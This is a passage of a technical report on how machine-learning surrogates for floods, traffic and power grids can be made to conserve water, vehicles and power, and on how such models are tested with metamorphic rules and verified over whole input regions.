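| Remedy | How it works | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | Training adds a cost for imbalance | Nothing for a new case | Tuning the penalty's weight; sometimes lower accuracy |
| Conserving structure | The network can only store, move or release the quantity | An exact balance of whatever the network tracks | More computing; less freedom to compensate for faulty data |
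| Projection | A final step moves the output to a nearby balanced answer | Only the balance or limits written into that step | Extra equations for each prediction |
| Learned flux | The network calculates only the exchange between neighbouring cells of a conventional solver | Whatever leaves one cell enters the next | The solver's short time steps remain |

The last three can act as hard constraints, which hold for every input and not just on average over the training data.

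### What a soft penalty leaves behind

A soft penalty adds the squared residual to the training error, with a weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses:

$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda R^2$$

The two terms can pull in different directions. Suppose the training data pull the stored volume $S$ toward 1.1 million cubic metres, while the balance requires 0.9 million. Training then minimizes $(S-1.1)^2+\lambda(S-0.9)^2$, and the best compromise is

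$$S=\frac{1.1+0.9\lambda}{1+\lambda},\qquad R=\frac{0.2}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty weight of $\lambda=1$ the residual is 0.1 million, and with $\lambda=9$ it is 0.02 million. No finite weight brings it to zero. The penalty also acts only during training, so nothing enforces the balance when the model forecasts a new storm.

Models labeled "physics-informed" use penalties of very different strength. *DUALFloodGNN* (2025), a flood model built on a graph neural network, has one penalty for the water in the whole catchment and another for each node, which ties the node's stored volume to the flows along its links. The second penalty can catch water that appears in the wrong place. *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction* (2026) cannot include flows because its model predicts only depth. It averages the change in depth over blocks of five by five cells and penalizes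 any rise beyond an allowance for rain. The penalty for water that disappears is one-tenth as strong. The paper states that this does not enforce exact mass balance.

For roads, *Harnessing Floating Car Data, Traffic Camera Observations, and Network Flow Analysis* (2026) penalizes only changes above a tolerance in the total number of vehicles on the network. A model could satisfy that penalty while creating cars in one district and deleting a similar number in another. When a supplier calls a model "physics-informed", an agency should ask which balance the penalty covers and over what area.

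Strengthening the physics term can make a surrogate less accurate. *Finite Volume-Informed Neural Network Framework for 2D Shallow Water Equations* (2026) reports that a network trained on the flow equations alone can collapse to a state with almost no flow, because nearly still water almost satisfies the equations even though it does not match the river. Adding a few velocity measurements to the training data prevented this.

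### Traffic models that gained nothing from the physics

In *Potential failures of physics-informed machine learning in traffic flow modeling*, Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025) count a physics-informed model as a failure unless it beats both the same network without physics and the physics model alone by more than 1%.

They tested two versions on detector data from Utah. One used the LWR model, which combines conservation of vehicles with a rule linking speed to density. The other used the ARZ model, which adds an equation for how drivers adjust their speed. They tried 15 weights for the physics penalty and kept the best. Their error measure is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for a model that predicts zero everywhere.

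The ARZ penalty reduced the density error by 0.5% and the speed error by 1.2%. The LWR penalty increased the density error by 0.2% and reduced the speed error by 0.6%. Only one of these four results meets the threshold, and only narrowly. The density errors were about 0.63 with or without a physics penalty, so neither kind of model estimated density well on this road.

When Lei and colleagues then trained on the physics alone, the ARZ version had errors of 1.00 for both density and speed, the same as a model that predicts zero everywhere. This looks like the collapse in the flood example, since predicting an empty road also satisfies conservation of vehicles.

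They trace the failure to the data. A numerical traffic solver is stable only if a disturbance cannot cross more than one grid cell in one time step. At a top speed of 30 metres a second, this requires

$$\Delta t\le\frac{\Delta x}{30}$$

The Utah detectors stood 113 to 1,191 metres apart, which limits the averaging interval to between about 4 and 40 seconds, depending on the spacing. Their readings were averaged over 300 seconds, 8 to 79 times the limit. A queue that forms and clears within five minutes barely shows in such averages, so a model that leaves it out can still have a small residual. Lei and colleagues call these residuals misleadingly small, and their warning applies to any balance check on averaged data.

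The limit is a rule for numerical solvers, and Lei and colleagues treat it only as a guide for neural networks. Their best supporting evidence is a contrasting case, *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Traffic State and Fundamental Diagram Estimation* (2021), in which physics-informed models generally beat the alternatives. Its simulated detectors were 52 to 226 metres apart and took readings every 1.5 seconds, well within the limit. But dense data may not be enough. *On the Limitations of Physics-informed Deep Learning* (2023) used field data from the same source and found that a conventional solver sometimes did better than the physics-informed network. A cleaner test would average the dense data over five minutes, retrain the successful model, and check whether its advantage disappears.

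### Accurate angles and unbalanced power

The clearest evidence that physics-informed training does not guarantee conservation comes from power grids. In *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026) trained four neural power flow models on a 2,224-bus model of the grid in Great Britain. They solved 37,022 operating conditions with the Newton–Raphson method and split them equally among training, validation and testing. They also included a baseline that ignores the inputs and always predicts each bus's average voltage and angle.

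The table shows typical angle errors and the average imbalance per bus in MVA, a unit that combines real and reactive power. The last two columns show the imbalance after corrections that Kim and colleagues applied to the finished models.

| Model | Angle error | Imbalance, uncorrected | After removing average bias | After bias removal and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for each bus | 6.8° | 12 | | |
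| PIGNN-GC | 1.1° | 32 | 17 | 5.5 |
| GridSFM | 2.3° | 27 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| gridfm-graphkit | 0.4° | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| LUMINA | 2.7° | 130 | 21 | 6.7 |

All four networks estimated angles much better than the baseline, but three of them left more power unaccounted for than it did. A supplier who quoted only the angle errors would therefore be very misleading. At least three of the networks used power flow residuals. Kim and colleagues did not train the same networks without them, so the experiment cannot show how much the residuals helped, but it does show that they were not enough to ensure that power was conserved.

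The single-line example explains most of this. In exact solutions, voltages and angles vary across the grid in a few broad patterns. Kim and colleagues found that 16 patterns accounted for 98.8% of the variation in voltage magnitude, and another 16 for 99.7% of the variation in angle. The baseline's errors follow these patterns, so its errors at neighbouring buses tend to be similar, but part of the networks' errors falls outside them. When Kim and colleagues tried random errors of equal size, those outside the patterns typically produced about 1,560 times as much imbalance as those inside.

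Their correction removes the parts of a prediction that do not fit the patterns:

$$\hat x_{\text{new}}=\bar x+P\left(\hat x-\hat b-\bar x\right)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the network's prediction, $\hat b$ its average error in training, $\bar x$ the average exact solution, and $P$ a matrix that keeps only the 32 patterns. The correction needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time. It reduced GridSFM's imbalance on all 31 grids that Kim and colleagues tested.

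The filter does not guarantee balance, because the 1% of the variation it discards also carries power. Even the exact solutions have an average imbalance of about 4 MVA after filtering, and the corrected networks are already close to that floor. The imbalance at the worst bus is much larger than the average. For gridfm-graphkit, it fell from about 2,000 MVA to about 500 MVA, which is still the output of a large power station.

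The patterns depend on the training data. When Kim and colleagues shifted demand between 14 zones without changing the total, PIGNN-GC's corrected imbalance rose from 5.8 to 10 MVA. Refitting the correction to the new conditions reduced it to 6.8 MVA.

A single Newton–Raphson step after the correction reduced the average imbalance to between 0.07 and 0.17 MVA in all four models. This is probably the most practical result in the paper, although it brings back the physics-based solver. A full solution usually needs only a few such steps, so the speed gain is limited to the steps the network saves.

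### A network that can only move water

Instead of penalizing imbalance, developers can build the balance into the network. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, introduced the mass-conserving LSTM, whose memory $c$ holds water. At each step it does three things:

$$m_t=R_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,x_t,\qquad c_t=(1-o_t)\odot m_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot m_t$$

Each column of $R_t$ sums to 1, so the matrix moves stored water between memory cells without changing the total. The entries of the gate $i_t$ also sum to 1, so it divides all the new rain $x_t$ among the cells. The output gate $o_t$ then releases a fraction of each cell's water as $h_t$, and the rest stays. Temperature, sunshine and the other inputs affect only the gates, so they can change where the water goes but not the total amount.

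Suppose the network's two cells hold 30 and 10 mm of water, and 20 mm of rain falls in a day. The network moves a tenth of the first cell's water to the second, giving 27 and 13 mm, then splits the rain 15 and 5, giving 42 and 18 mm. With output gates of 0.1 and 0.5, the cells release 4.2 and 9 mm and keep 37.8 and 9 mm. These four amounts add up to 60 mm, the 40 mm already stored plus the 20 mm of rain. Hoedt and colleagues prove that the total is conserved at every step, whatever the trained weights.

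Some of the released water evaporates or sinks into deep aquifers instead of reaching the river, and few catchments have measurements of either loss. The model therefore sets aside some memory cells for these losses and leaves their water out of the river's flow. If the second cell is a loss cell, the river gets 4.2 mm. With the two gate values swapped, it would get 21 mm. Both forecasts conserve water exactly, although one is five times the other. The constraint mainly prevents the model from forecasting more flow than rain and storage can supply.

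*Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) describes a related network with a separate gate for losses, so a hydrologist can more easily inspect the losses and compare them with estimates of evaporation.

The river version of the mass-conserving LSTM also needs more computation than an ordinary LSTM, because the work per step grows with the cube of the number of memory cells rather than the square. A fixed $R$ avoids most of the extra work.

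The same care is needed with any hard constraint, since it guarantees only the property that its developers wrote down. In *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* (2026), one design for the link between speed and density is

$$v(\rho)=\rho(1-\rho)\,\phi(\rho)+(1-\rho)\,v_{\text{free}}$$

where $\rho$ runs from 0 for an empty road to 1 for a complete jam and $\phi$ is a neural network. Speed is always $v_{\text{free}}$ on an empty road and zero in a jam. In between it can go wrong. If $v_{\text{free}}$ is 100 km/h and $\phi$ is 300 at half density, the formula gives 125 km/h, so drivers would go faster in traffic than on an empty road. The paper notes that the design also permits negative speeds, and discusses networks that rule out both by allowing speed only to fall as density rises.

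### Correcting the output by projection

Projection leaves the network alone and adjusts its answer. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) imposes conservation at road junctions as a hard constraint on a traffic forecast. The constraint has the form $Ay=b$, where $y$ lists the flows, $A$ records which roads enter and leave each junction, and $b$ is the number of vehicles that stay there, often zero if the period is long enough for traffic to clear. A standard way to meet such a constraint is to take the closest set of flows that satisfies it:

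$$y=\hat y-A^{\top}\left(AA^{\top}\right)^{-1}\left(A\hat y-b\right)$$

Suppose a network predicts 600 and 400 vehicles an hour on two roads into a junction and 1,090 on the only road out, with $b=0$. The projection splits the 90-vehicle mismatch equally among the three flows, giving 630, 430 and 1,060. If the true flows are 650, 440 and 1,090, the projection brings both inflows closer to the truth but makes a correct outflow 30 too low.

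In general, if the true flows satisfy the constraint, the projection can never increase the total distance from them, but it can make the estimate for an individual road worse. If the constraint is wrong, for example because a queue is growing at the junction and $b$ should not be zero, the total distance can also increase.

The calculation takes little computing for linear constraints like these. The AC power flow equations are nonlinear, and satisfying them exactly requires something close to a conventional solution. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) notes that penalties cannot guarantee feasible answers and that projection may take significant extra computing. Some methods have the network predict only part of the answer and then solve the power flow equations for the rest.

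Developers can save time by correcting predictions to satisfy a simpler balance. *Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) adjusts generators until their total output matches total demand to within 0.005 MW. Suppose two generators can produce up to 200 and 100 MW, demand is 275 MW, and the neural network predicts outputs of 150 and 95 MW. The method divides the missing 30 MW in proportion to the generators' ranges, adding 20 MW to the first and 10 MW to the second. This puts the second generator over its limit, so the method cuts it back to 100 MW and shares out the remaining 5 MW in the next round. It reaches 175 and 100 MW within eight rounds.

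The method stops after 15 rounds. If the only generator with spare capacity accounts for 5% of the total range, each round closes 5% of the remaining gap, so almost half of the original gap would be left at the end. The check also omits the power that lines lose as heat, so a plan that passes it exactly would leave a real grid slightly short. The plan could also overload a line, because the check ignores where the power flows.

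Grid operators also need answers that respect limits on voltage and equipment. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) moves an unacceptable answer $f$ toward a known safe one, $f_{\text{safe}}$:

$$\tilde f=\kappa\,(f-f_{\text{safe}})+f_{\text{safe}},\qquad 0\le\kappa\le1$$

The program tries $\kappa=0.5$, raises $\kappa$ if the result is within limits and lowers it if not, and keeps halving the interval. It needs a safe answer to start from, which in the paper comes from a more cautious approximation of the grid equations. The final result is safe according to the equations used in the check, but it may be more expensive than necessary.

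A flood model can also conserve a volume that is wrong. In *Physically Anchored Multi-Resolution Neural Operator Framework for Flood Inundation Prediction*, Behroozi, Lawson and Shen predict a coarse flood map and then refine it. For each coarse cell, they find the flat water level that holds the predicted volume over the detailed terrain. If the coarse depth is 0.2 metres and half the cell lies a metre higher than the other half, the water fills the lower half to 0.4 metres. A second network then moves water within a small window, with corrections that must sum to zero, so any error in the coarse map's total volume remains.

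This correction makes the detailed map hold the same volume of water as the coarse map, but it doesn't make that volume match the river's inflow minus its outflow. If the coarse network creates 11% too much water, the detailed map will have too much as well. Even the match with the coarse map is not quite exact, because the final step replaces negative depths with zero. If the correction takes 5 cm from a spot that has only 2 cm, the map gains the missing 3 cm. Behroozi and colleagues usefully score the total volume against the simulator's, but an agency would also want the residual computed from the river flows.

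### Learned fluxes in a conventional solver

Wu, Liang and Chen (2026), in *A Structure-Preserving Neural Flux Surrogate for Efficient Shallow-Water Modelling*, replace only one part of the flood simulator. A conventional solver divides the ground into cells and, at every time step, calculates the flux $F$, the flow of water across each boundary between two cells. In one dimension the depth in cell $i$ then changes as

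$$h_i^{\text{new}}=h_i-\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta x}\left(F_{i+1/2}-F_{i-1/2}\right)$$

The flux calculation takes much of the computing time, so Wu and colleagues replace it with a neural network and keep the rest of the solver. The flux $F_{i+1/2}$ leaves cell $i$ and enters cell $i+1$, so the internal fluxes cancel when all the cells are added up, and the total changes only through the outer edges. This is true even if the network estimates the fluxes badly.

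Suppose the cells are 10 metres wide and the network overestimates the flux from one cell to its neighbour by 0.1 square metres a second for 10 seconds. The first cell ends up 10 cm too shallow and the neighbour 10 cm too deep, but the balance residual is still zero.

Wu and colleagues report that the network works on meshes of other densities and from new starting conditions without retraining, because it takes as input only the conditions on either side of a boundary. They argue that models which predict whole flood maps usually need retraining in such cases, and fail to conserve water over long runs because they rely on soft penalties.

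Keeping the solver limits the speed gain because it still has to take short time steps. If flux calculations took 70% of the running time, even an instant network would make the solver only 3.3 times faster. The Têt emulator avoids this limit because it replaces the whole calculation. Wu and colleagues' conference abstract gives no figures for speed or accuracy, so the actual gain is still unknown.

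### Does conservation make forecasts better?

Building a conservation law into a model sometimes improves its forecasts. Hoedt and colleagues' mass-conserving LSTM predicted outbound traffic from inbound traffic better than an ordinary LSTM in Berlin, Istanbul and Moscow. On 447 US river basins, the ordinary LSTM had the higher median NSE, 0.763 against 0.744, but the mass-conserving version was slightly better on the highest 2% of flows, which it underestimated by 14.7% instead of 15.7%. That advantage disappeared in a later test that withheld extreme floods from training.

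The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that conserving water might be a disadvantage, because a model that must do so cannot correct for errors in rain and river records as freely as an ordinary LSTM can. If so, this could explain why LSTMs beat traditional models, nearly all of which conserve water.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested the idea on 530 US basins. They used two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ, so at least one must be wrong. Daymet's totals are generally higher in the wetter eastern basins. They compared an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM, and the Sacramento bucket model, which also conserves water. They trained the two networks on all the basins together and tuned the Sacramento model to each basin separately. The table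 gives the median NSE over a separate ten-year test period.

| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The mass-conserving LSTM scored almost the same as the ordinary LSTM, so conservation is not the main reason the Sacramento model scored lower. With Daymet weather data, conservation accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.12 gap between the ordinary LSTM and the Sacramento model. Most of the gap must come from other features of the Sacramento model, such as its fixed equations for soil and runoff.

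Frame and colleagues still conclude that conservation generally harms prediction, but the evidence for that is weaker. The 0.01 difference is within the reported uncertainty. With Daymet data, the ordinary LSTM had the better KGE in 323 basins and the conserving one in 208, but with NLDAS the conserving one did better in 282 and the ordinary one in 249. The ordinary LSTM did score higher with both datasets on a measure of how much information the forecasts carry about the real flow. Conservation seems likely to reduce accuracy slightly, but the effect may vary with the data.

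The Sacramento model predicted too much river flow in the eastern United States when it used Daymet, so Daymet probably overstates rainfall there. But both networks forecast better with Daymet than with NLDAS. They apparently learned to correct Daymet's bias, which varies from place to place, and still benefit from its better information about when and where rain falls. An agency that chose NLDAS because Daymet's totals do not balance would have had worse forecasts from either network.

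This test is easier for the conserving network than it may appear, because the network can send surplus water to a loss cell when a rainfall record is too high. The test is harder when the record is too low, as in the two large US floods already described, or when a catchment gains unmeasured water through canals or through springs fed from outside it.

A conserving model can hide such a gap for years. Suppose a catchment gets 800 mm of rain a year, loses 500 mm to evaporation and gains 100 mm from a spring that nobody measures, so the river carries 400 mm. A conserving model that does not include the spring can match the river by setting its losses at 400 mm, half the rain. Its residual is zero and its flow is right. In a dry year with 600 mm of rain, 450 mm of evaporation and the same 100 mm from the spring, the river carries 250 mm. A model that still loses half the rain predicts 300 mm,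 a fifth too much. A conservation check would not catch this error, because the model's residual is still zero.

The same limit applies to grids. A residual checks the predicted voltages against the operator's own list of lines and loads. If that list still shows a line in service an hour after it opened, a surrogate can satisfy the equations exactly for the grid as it was before the line opened.

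Frame and colleagues accept that some uses need strict conservation. In a long climate simulation, small unexplained losses can add up to a significant share of the world's water. A reservoir operator who plans a season's releases from a sequence of forecasts has a milder version of this problem, because each day's loss carries over to the next. A forecaster who needs only tomorrow's peak at one gauge can accept a model that does not conserve water if it has a good record on real floods.

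## Testing how the model responds to changed inputs

A conservation check examines one prediction at a time, so it cannot detect that a model forecasts a smaller flood when more rain falls. Both forecasts may pass the check. Testers can find such faults by running the model twice with one input changed and comparing the results. They don't need to know the correct result of either run, only how the two results should be related. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

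| Change to the input | What must follow |
|---|---|
| 10% more rain | The flood peak does not fall |
| 3 °C warmer, same rain, no snow in the catchment | Yearly flow does not rise, and evaporation stays within what the weather allows |
| One of three lanes closed | The flow past the closure does not exceed the capacity of two lanes |
| Every voltage angle raised by the same amount | All power flows stay the same |

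Adding the same amount to every voltage angle leaves power flows exactly unchanged, because they depend only on differences between angles. Suppose a surrogate that estimates the flow on a line from the angles at its ends has learned $10\,\theta_1-9.8\,\theta_2$, in units of 100 MW. This is almost right when both angles are near zero. If both angles rise by 0.1 radians, the real flow stays the same but the estimate rises by 0.02, or 2 MW.

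### Writing a rule and counting violations

Closing a road can shorten journeys (Braess's paradox), so a traffic surrogate that predicts faster journeys after a closure may be correct. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If the city opens a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads, everyone does so, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Closing the link brings it back to 65. The rule in the table is safer than a rule that closures never shorten journeys, because it covers only the vehicles that pass the closure.

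Rules for river models also need conditions. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, expect more rain to raise the flow, but they allow for a brief fall just after the peak. Deeper water travels faster, so a bigger flood can pass a gauge sooner. A rule that extra rain must not reduce the flow on any later day could therefore fail a correct model of a long river, while a rule about the size of the peak would not.

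The tester then picks a change large enough to stand out from the model's random variation, runs many cases, and records the number and size of the violations. Suppose 10% more rain lowers the predicted peak in 60 of 2,000 storms. In 52 of them the peak falls by less than 0.5%, about as much as the forecast shifts when the developer retrains the model from another random start. In the other eight it falls by 5% to 12%, and all eight are large storms in one steep catchment above a town. The overall violation rate of 3% doesn't show that the largest violations occur in the storms for which the town needs warnings.

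A tester can also check the tests themselves. Li and colleagues, who built the HydroTuring tests for river models, accept a new test only if models known to obey the physics pass it and deliberately faulty ones fail. They wrote or adapted 18 models that obey the physics and 59 faulty ones. About half of their 37 tests compare two or more runs, since a model that ignores an input can pass any test based on a single run.

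Even a good set of rules misses some faults. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) applied 19 rules to software already in use and found eight problems that ordinary training and validation had missed. The rules caught 29 of the 44 bugs that the testers planted in a reference copy.

### More rain

Reichert and colleagues compared an LSTM trained on 671 US river basins with two bucket models, each tuned to one basin at a time. They picked 12 basins where all three models fitted the record very well, then raised the rainfall by 10%. Every model predicted more flow. In the four low, warm basins the increases were nearly the same, but in the four highest basins the LSTM predicted a considerably smaller and smoother increase than the bucket models did. All three models passed the test, but it doesn't show which model's increase is the right size.

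One way to judge the size of a surrogate's response is to compare it with past records. Hydrologists use the elasticity of flow, the percentage change in yearly flow for each 1% change in yearly rain, which is usually greater than 1. For example, if 1,000 mm of rain falls and 500 mm evaporates, the flow is 500 mm. If rain then increases by 10% and evaporation by 25 mm, the flow rises 15% to 575 mm, an elasticity of 1.5.

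In *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025) calculated elasticity for 148 catchments in northeastern North America. Their two LSTMs had median elasticities of 1.51 and 1.55, while their three best traditional models had medians of 1.65 to 1.77. An earlier study of flow records from 20 catchments in the same region found values below 1.5 in three-quarters of them. The LSTMs gave values below 1.5 in 48% and 37% of catchments, compared with 7% to 23% for the three traditional models. The LSTMs' weaker response was therefore probably more realistic here. This result concerns yearly totals, so it does not show that the LSTM's falling runoff fraction in extreme storms is realistic.

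### Warmer air

When Reichert and colleagues raised the temperature by 1 °C, the two bucket models predicted less flow in the low, warm basins, as expected, because warming increases evaporation. The LSTM often predicted more flow, especially during floods. When they retrained it on only the 211 basins with a mean elevation below 300 metres, it mostly predicted less flow. Both versions fitted the flow records very well, so a user could not have told from their accuracy on past flows that the direction of the response depended on which basins were in the training set. Yang and Chui (2021), in *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, had already found that a model's accuracy and the consistency of its responses were uncorrelated.

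A model can also respond in the right direction for the wrong reason. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) describes an LSTM that was given two years of average temperatures and no rain or snow. It still produced a yearly cycle of flow that rose with the temperature. Warming the input by about 2 °C raised the winter flow and lowered the flow in the melt season, as a hydrologist would expect in a snowy basin, even though the input contained no snow. A warming test alone would have missed this error, which a test without rain or snow reveals.

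Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, tested for this kind of fault on a larger scale. (Razavi is also one of the critics of Google's flood model.) They took an LSTM that performed well in 672 North American catchments and measured how its predicted flow responded, day by day, to a short pulse in one input. In more than 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, a brief rise in temperature increased the predicted flow and made it respond faster, even without rain. In snow-dominated catchments, the LSTM often used potential evaporation (the amount that would evaporate if water were unlimited) as a stand-in for the warmth that melts snow.

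Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes, including seasonal patterns that make the effects of different inputs hard to separate and training on very different kinds of river together. For example, if warm spells in some catchments tend to come with rain, an LSTM could learn to treat warmth as a sign of flow. That does little harm while warmth and rain occur together, but it would matter in a dry heatwave or a study of a warmer climate.

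Experts agree that warming should reduce flow in a snow-free catchment if rainfall stays the same, but they disagree about how much, partly because they calculate potential evaporation differently. Some formulas depend almost entirely on temperature, while others start from the energy that reaches the ground, which changes much less as the air warms.

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, used this disagreement as a test. They trained models on rivers around the Great Lakes with each kind of formula, then raised the input temperatures by 4 °C. A model that has learned how evaporation affects flow should predict a smaller loss of water when the energy-based formula gives a smaller increase in potential evaporation. The table gives the median change in average flow.

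| Model | Temperature formula | Energy formula |
|---|---|---|
| Three process-based models | −17% to −25% | −6% to −9% |
| LSTM | About the same as with the energy formula | −20% |

A mass-conserving LSTM was also fairly insensitive to the formula, so conserving water alone did not correct the response. A version that also capped losses at potential evaporation closely matched the process-based models.

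Wi and Steinschneider then looked at 531 US basins to explain the LSTM's large losses. Among pairs of basins with nearly equal rain, one that is 4 °C warmer has about 20% less flow and gets about 9% more sunlight. Its potential evaporation is about 20% higher, whereas warming alone, with the same sunlight, would raise it by 9% to 14%. An LSTM trained across these basins learns how flow differs between cool places and warm, sunny ones, and then applies that difference to a place that has become warmer but no sunnier.

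Martel and colleagues see the same feature of LSTMs as an advantage. They trained one LSTM on 1,000 extra catchments, many of them in warmer places, and argue that its training data therefore already cover the future climate of the 148 catchments they studied. To test this, they found present-day catchments that resemble each river's projected climate and compared the predictions with the flows measured there. The LSTM with the extra training did best, but it had an unfair advantage because the comparison catchments came from the same 1,000. Their other LSTM, which was not trained on those catchments, came second, which is better evidence for their view. Wi and Steinschneider's objection still applies, because a comparison with warmer places cannot separate the effect of warmth from that of sunlight.

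Recorded warming offers a more direct check. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, ran Klemeš's differential split-sample test on 918 catchments in Central Europe, training models on 1960 to 1990 and testing them on the warmer period from 2000 to 2023. Measured average flows fell by 4.6% to 9.4%, while the LSTM simulated a fall of 8.5% to 12.6%. The bucket model HBV and a hybrid built around it both matched the measured changes well. The LSTM was still the most accurate of the three overall, though it lost slightly more accuracy in the warmer period. All three models lost more accuracy in snowy catchments.

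The results differ in direction as well as size:

| Study | Warming | LSTM's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reichert and colleagues, low basins | 1 °C, imposed | Often the wrong sign |
| Wi and Steinschneider | 4 °C, imposed | Too strong |
| Martel and colleagues | 3 and 6 °C, imposed | Weaker than traditional models with the extra catchments, stronger without them |
| Bohl and colleagues | Recorded | Too strong |
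| Li and colleagues, invented catchment | 3 °C, imposed | Right sign, often too weak |

An LSTM's response to warming evidently depends on its training basins and inputs, so an agency cannot rely on results published for a different LSTM. The tester also has to decide how warming should change each input. Many LSTMs receive fixed values for each catchment, such as its average temperature. When Li and colleagues let those values change with the weather, their LSTM responded more strongly. When Wi and Steinschneider did the same, their Great Lakes networks predicted more flow instead of less in 15% to 40% of locations, depending on the network and formula.

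### Conventional models break the rules too

Temperature formulas common in conventional models made those models lose implausible amounts of water in Wi and Steinschneider's test. All four conventional models in Martel and colleagues' study use formulas of that kind, so they are a doubtful benchmark for how models should respond to warming. Ley, Bormann and Casper (2025) similarly question whether an evaporation formula that works well in their study region today will work in a future climate, and say that an LSTM also needs physical limits.

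Li and colleagues ran the same tests on 22 process-based models and seven learned or hybrid ones. Excluding tests that did not apply, the process-based models passed 76% and the others 74%. In a basic water-balance test, three process-based models evaporated more than the weather allowed, one of them by 27%. Another stored 20.3 mm of water on leaves that could hold 2 mm. When a test removed 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, 20 of 27 models showed no change, perhaps because many cannot represent such withdrawals.

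Li and colleagues' LSTM outputs only flow, so they could score it on just 11 tests, of which it failed six. In one, it predicted that a 120 mm storm would lower the flow on a later day. In another, it gave very different flow totals for the same month of weather in hourly and daily steps, because it treated each hourly rate as a daily amount. The second failure arguably comes from how the model was used rather than from its physics, but an agency that switches to hourly data would want to know about it.

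Five versions of one mass-conserving network, saved at different stages of training, all conserved water almost exactly, but each failed between two and six other tests. In the worst case, the network predicted that a wet catchment would send less of a storm's rain to the river than a dry one. A developer could use such tests to choose among saved versions, but the tests would then no longer count as independent evidence. An agency should therefore keep some of its own tests private.

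### Searching a whole region for the worst case

Each of these tests tries only particular cases and may miss the worst one. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, showed how to cover every case in a region for neural networks that judge whether a power grid is secure. Their method works because many networks are built from neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, which makes the network piecewise linear, or made of flat pieces joined at folds.

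A network with one such neuron is enough to show the method. A generator sends $x$ megawatts, between 0 and 100, to a town over two identical lines, so each line carries $0.5x$. The network predicts

$$\hat y=0.6x-0.3h,\qquad h=\max(0,\;x-40)$$

Four test cases give these results, in megawatts.

| Power sent | True flow per line | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| 30 | 15 | 18 | +3 |
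| 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 80 | 40 | 36 | −4 |

To find the largest underestimate over the whole range, the tester replaces the "max" with a switch $z$ that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on:

$$\text{maximize}\quad 0.5x-(0.6x-0.3h)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad h\ge 0,\quad h\ge x-40,\quad h\le 60z,\quad h\le x-40z,\quad 0\le x\le 100,\quad z\in\{0,1\}$$

With $z=0$, the rules force $h=0$ and $x\le40$, so the underestimate is $-0.1x$, which is never above zero. With $z=1$, they force $h=x-40$ and $x\ge40$, so the underestimate is $0.2x-12$, which reaches its maximum of 8 at $x=100$. At that point each line carries 50 MW but the network predicts 42, an error twice as large as any in the four test cases. If the lines are rated at 45 MW, the network would predict safe flows on overloaded lines.

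The same network satisfies, across the whole range, the rule that sending more power must not lower the predicted flow. Its prediction rises by 0.6 MW for each extra megawatt below 40 MW and by 0.3 MW for each one above. The rule tests only the direction of the change, so a model that satisfies it everywhere can still be dangerously wrong about the size.

A problem with linear rules and on-off switches is called a mixed-integer linear program, and standard software solves it. Each neuron that could be on or off within the region adds a switch, so 100 of them allow $2^{100}$ combinations. The software avoids trying them all by proving that whole groups contain no error larger than the largest found so far, but the solving time can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. If the software stops early, it still gives a bound. For example, it might find a case with an 8 MW error and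 prove that no error in the region exceeds 11 MW.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied the method to networks that label the state of a grid as safe or unsafe. They used it to map the range of inputs that receive each label and to search systematically for adversarial examples, where a tiny change in the input flips the label. On benchmark grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses, they tested whether the grid survives the loss of any one component and whether it settles after a small disturbance. Solvers and computers have improved since 2019, so 162 buses is not a limit today, but it is far below the 2,224-bus model of the British grid on which Kim and colleagues trained their power flow networks. The number of neurons also matters at least as much as the number of buses.

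The worked example was also easy because the true flow was linear. The AC power flow equations contain products and sines, so a program that compares a network with them must either approximate them or solve a much harder problem. LSTMs are also hard to check because their gates multiply numbers and their tanh functions are nonlinear. However, the upper limit on an LSTM's predicted flow is a simple worst-case bound that needs no solver.

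Such a guarantee covers only the chosen region and reference. If one line opens, the true flow on the other doubles, and the 8 MW bound no longer applies.

### What explanation methods add

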